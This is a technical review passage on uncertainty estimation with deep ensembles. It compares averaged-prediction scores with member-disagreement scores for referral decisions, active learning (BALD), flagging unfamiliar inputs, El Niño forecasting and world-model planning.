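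Another approach is to tie each member to its own random draw from the prior throughout training. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) describes these anchored ensembles as a remedy for members that collapse onto the same function. Young's linear model supports the idea, because its members are exact posterior samples if their starting weights have the variance of the prior. But the developer has to choose a prior over the network's weights that expresses sensible beliefs about unfamiliar inputs, which is difficult.

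Other methods reward members for making different predictions. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets, using four ways of encouraging or discouraging diversity. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it made 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. Discouraging diversity left 74% of 149 large-network ensembles as good as before or better. In ensembles of three networks on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 70.2% when diversity was encouraged most strongly.

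Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to the many predictions that large networks already get right with high confidence. If four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.98, they can only become more diverse if at least one lowers its probability. If one member drops to 0.5, the average falls to 0.86 and its log loss rises from 0.02 to 0.15. Ideally, rewarding diversity would affect only the inputs that the ensemble gets wrong, but an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward produced high diversity. Small networks make more errors, so they have more to gain from diversity. In regression, even large networks could benefit because errors can cancel. For example, if the correct value is 10, predictions of 9 and 11 average to the correct value.

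These experiments measured accuracy, loss and calibration, including accuracy on newly collected images of the same classes, but not the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Detection can improve even as classification gets worse, as happened in some of the ensembles that Rubinstein and colleagues trained to disagree. Abe and colleagues also left out methods that push the weights apart, so their results do not apply directly to those methods.

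## Which decisions the confusion affects

An averaged score that mixes noise with ignorance causes problems only when the two call for different responses from the user. The severity of these problems depends on how many of the user's inputs are ambiguous.

### Refusing to predict

Suppose a clinic's classifier can either make a prediction or refer the case to a doctor. A wrong prediction costs 1 and a referral costs $r$. If the averaged prediction is calibrated, the expected cost of predicting is one minus the confidence of the average, so the clinic should refer the case when

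$$1-\max_c \bar p_c(x) > r.$$

This rule needs only the averaged prediction. All five members output (0.6, 0.4) on input 1, while on input 2 three are certain of one class and two of the other. About 40% of predictions will be wrong in both cases, so with $r = 0.3$ the doctor should get both inputs. Mutual information would be a worse guide because it is zero on input 1, so the clinic would keep that prediction despite its error rate.

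Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well uncertainty scores predict errors on familiar ImageNet images. They measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Most methods, including deep ensembles, scored within 0.014 of a single ordinary network. The exceptions were two methods that directly predict a distribution over class probabilities, which predicted errors considerably better but classified images less accurately.

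The benchmark also measured the average accuracy on the remaining images as the share of rejected images rose from none to all. This average exceeded 0.91 for every method except the Mahalanobis score, and most methods were within 0.03 of each other. For a network with the baseline's accuracy of 78.5%, rejecting images at random would give about 0.785 and rejecting all the errors first would give 0.975, so the simple scores already achieve most of the possible gain.

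For deep ensembles, the disagreement scores were among the worst at predicting errors. This fits the argument about drawbacks, but it isn't a general rule. In a network that models noise in its own internal features, disagreement between random draws predicted errors as well as the other scores did. Ignoring ambiguity makes a score worse at predicting errors when ambiguity causes many of them. The Mahalanobis score, for example, was unrelated to human disagreement about labels and could hardly distinguish right from wrong predictions on familiar images.

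An ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, but its confidence cannot exceed their mean confidence. If the members are calibrated, the averaged prediction therefore tends to be underconfident, and a clinic that uses a fixed threshold refers too many cases. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* found this underconfidence in ensembles of 100 networks that forecast El Niño, and temperature scaling largely corrected it.

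### Choosing what to label

In active learning, a developer starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones, then repeatedly picks the examples whose labels should help most, pays someone to label them, and retrains the model. The developer wants to label inputs the model is uncertain about because it has seen too few like them, and to skip familiar but ambiguous inputs, since another label for one of those improves the model very little.

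Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed picking the input $x$ whose label $y$ would, on average, reveal most about the model's parameters $w$. For a large model, nobody can easily compute the entropy of a belief about $w$. But information is symmetric, so entropies of the label give the same quantity:

$$H(w\mid\mathcal D)-\mathbb E_{y}\,H(w\mid\mathcal D,x,y)=H(y\mid x,\mathcal D)-\mathbb E_{w}\,H(y\mid x,w).$$

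The right-hand side is mutual information. Houlsby and colleagues called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). Ranking inputs by the entropy of the average puts the blurred cat of input 1 ahead of the strange animal of input 4 for labelling, and BALD reverses that order. They tested BALD with Gaussian process classifiers on a range of small datasets. On average, it needed fewer labels than any other method they tried to reach the same accuracy.

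Mukhoti and colleagues ran the comparison with neural networks. They started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and added the five highest-scoring digits each round until they had 300. The ensembles had three members.

| Score used to pick digits | Labels needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 245 |
| Entropy of the average | 185 |
| Mutual information | 155 |
| Feature-space density | 160 |

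Choosing digits by mutual information required 30 fewer labels, even though MNIST contains few ambiguous digits. The next experiment used a pool of 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones from Dirty-MNIST, so 280 digits picked at random would include only about five clean ones. Accuracy peaked at 50% when digits were chosen by the entropy of a single network's prediction, but reached 70% after 240 labels when they were chosen by feature-space density. Mutual information also clearly beat the scores that mix the two kinds of uncertainty, and feature-space density's lead over the entropy of the averaged prediction grew as labels were added.

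A pool with sixty ambiguous digits for every clean one is an extreme case, and its construction favours mutual information. On other data the advantage can vanish. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), final accuracy was 61.9% with random selection, 62.8% with BALD and 63.4% with selection of the least confident predictions. The best method, at 64.0%, selected examples that covered the pool well. Each figure had an uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.5 points, so BALD's deficit against least-confidence selection is small, but there is no sign of an advantage over it.

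Results from Mucsányi and colleagues suggest why choosing images to label by low confidence can work on tidy data. They trained deep ensembles on 10% of CIFAR-10 and on all of it. With the full dataset, mutual information on test images fell from 0.161 to 0.037 nats, as expected. The average member entropy, which supposedly measures uncertainty that more data cannot reduce, also fell, from 0.235 to 0.084 nats. This fall accounted for 55% of the drop in the entropy of the averaged prediction. If most of the members' shared doubt comes from too little training data, labelling the images that cause it is a sensible use of the budget.

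Developers usually buy labels in batches, and BatchBALD, a version of BALD, scores a whole batch by its joint mutual information. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) reports that BatchBALD can also confuse the two kinds of uncertainty and pick very similar points. A likely reason is that a single noisy label gives little information about the class probabilities, so a second label for nearly the same input still adds some. The paper proposes measuring uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, without the noise in the labels.

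Another weakness of BALD is that it doesn't account for which inputs the model will later be used on. If a pool of digits contains stray photographs of furniture, the members may disagree strongly about the furniture, and labelling it would provide a lot of information about the parameters but little about digits. High epistemic uncertainty about an input is therefore not a sufficient reason to label it. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) instead scores an input by how much its label would reveal about the predictions the user needs.

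The same choice arises in tasks other than labelling whole images, such as interactive segmentation, where a person's prompts help a network outline an object. *BALD-SAM* (2026) applies BALD to this task and argues against relying on predictive uncertainty alone because it mixes ambiguity with ignorance.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Some systems send unfamiliar inputs to a person or switch to a safer fallback. How well this works depends on how rare such inputs are, which AUROC does not reflect.

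Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Of the other 9,900, 5% are ambiguous and the rest are clear. The averaged score flags 80% of the unfamiliar inputs, 60% of the ambiguous ones and 1% of the clear ones. A disagreement score flags only 50% of the unfamiliar inputs, in line with its weaker results on many image benchmarks, but it also flags just 1% of the familiar inputs, whether ambiguous or clear.

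| | Inputs per day | Flagged by averaged score | Flagged by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Familiar, ambiguous | 495 | 297 | 5 |
| Familiar, clear | 9,405 | 94 | 94 |
| Total | 10,000 | 471 | 149 |

Only 17% of the averaged score's alarms are for unfamiliar inputs. A reviewer who has time for 150 alarms a day, and takes them in order of arrival, sees about 25 unfamiliar inputs when using the averaged score. With disagreement instead, the reviewer sees all 50 of the unfamiliar inputs it flags. The averaged score is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the reviewer doesn't get to most of the ones it flags because ambiguous inputs take up too much of the day.

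Without any ambiguous inputs, the averaged score does better. It raises 179 alarms, and the reviewer sees about 67 unfamiliar inputs, compared with 50 using disagreement. At these rates, the two scores perform equally well when about 1% of the familiar inputs are ambiguous. The averaged score can therefore do better on a benchmark with very few ambiguous images, while disagreement would work better in a hospital or factory where a few per cent of the familiar inputs are ambiguous. The break-even point depends heavily on the assumed rates, so a developer would have to measure them on the system's own inputs.

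Raising the threshold helps only if unfamiliar inputs score higher than ambiguous ones. If their scores overlap, a higher threshold removes both kinds from the queue. Flagging an ambiguous input can still be useful, since a doctor who can order another test may well settle a case that the scan alone cannot. Crowding the queue with ambiguous inputs does harm when the reviewer's task is to find new kinds of input, or when the fallback doesn't help with inputs that are merely ambiguous.

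Mukhoti and colleagues propose using two scores in sequence, starting with feature-space density. If the density is low, users should not trust the class probabilities. If it is high, the entropy of the prediction indicates whether the input is clear or ambiguous. A developer could use mutual information instead of density, but in either case the second check does not catch unfamiliar inputs that the first one misses.

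### Forecasting in a changed climate

El Niño forecasts are a useful test because even a perfect model would often be unsure. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* used climate simulations for 1850 to 2100, so the correct answers for future decades were available. Each network received three months of data on sea temperature, ocean heat and wind. For each of the next 24 months, it predicted which of four classes the tropical Pacific would be in, from strong La Niña to strong El Niño. One ensemble of 100 networks trained only on the years 1850 to 1949, another on data up to 2024, and a third on data up to 2098.

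On familiar data, the average member entropy followed known limits of predictability. For example, it was high for forecasts that extended through the northern spring, which are hard for every El Niño model. An alarm based on the averaged score would therefore tend to go off for such forecasts every year, even if the climate had not changed.

From about 2040, the forecasts got worse, and the variance between members rose with the error at every lead time. The rise was much larger in the two ensembles that had not trained on future decades. The average member entropy also rose for forecasts up to about six months ahead, but it fell for those more than about ten months ahead, so at these longer lead times the members became slightly more confident as their forecasts got worse.

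At long lead times, the individual members' predictions become less uncertain, which would offset some of the rise in disagreement in the entropy of the averaged prediction. The study did not test this entropy as a warning sign. It also measured disagreement by variance instead of mutual information, so the size of the offset is unknown.

In the image experiments described earlier, the individual members' uncertainty usually detected unfamiliar inputs better than their disagreement did. The El Niño results probably differ because the data are noisier. Two years ahead, the El Niño ensembles were right only slightly more than a third of the time, compared with a quarter by chance. Calibrated members must already be very uncertain about such forecasts, so their uncertainty can rise only a little when the climate changes.

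Disagreement was a good sign that conditions had changed but a poor guide to the size of the errors. It rose by similar amounts whatever phase the Pacific was in when the forecast was made, but accuracy fell most for forecasts made during La Niña.

### Planning with a learned model

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change after an action, so that a robot or other agent can test plans before acting. Developers often use ensemble disagreement to steer the agent away from plans whose outcomes the model cannot predict well. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tests whether this disagreement is a reliable signal for a simulated running animal.

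Five predictors shared one frozen image network but were trained from different random seeds. They forecast the image features that would follow a series of actions. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, which kept the animal close to the training data, the rank correlation between the predictors' disagreement and their error was 0.678. When the actions were random, it was 0.027, with a 95% interval that included zero. The correlation weakened as either the starting situations or the actions became less familiar.

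The predictors output features rather than class probabilities, so this experiment does not compare disagreement with an averaged score. It does show that replacing the averaged score with disagreement may not help where it is most needed. The shared image network may have contributed to the failure, as it probably did in the ImageNet test of PDS, but Vakalis did not establish a cause.

Disagreement was more reliable in two other types of world model, with rank correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 over a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Vakalis also added a measure of distance from the training data, with equal weight, which raised the correlation by 0.024 in the first type of model but lowered it by 0.020 and 0.028 in the other two. A correction tuned on one ensemble therefore needs to be tested again on the next. Errors matter more for a planner than for a passive classifier, because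 a planner searches for actions with high predicted rewards and can choose exactly those whose consequences the model gets wrong.
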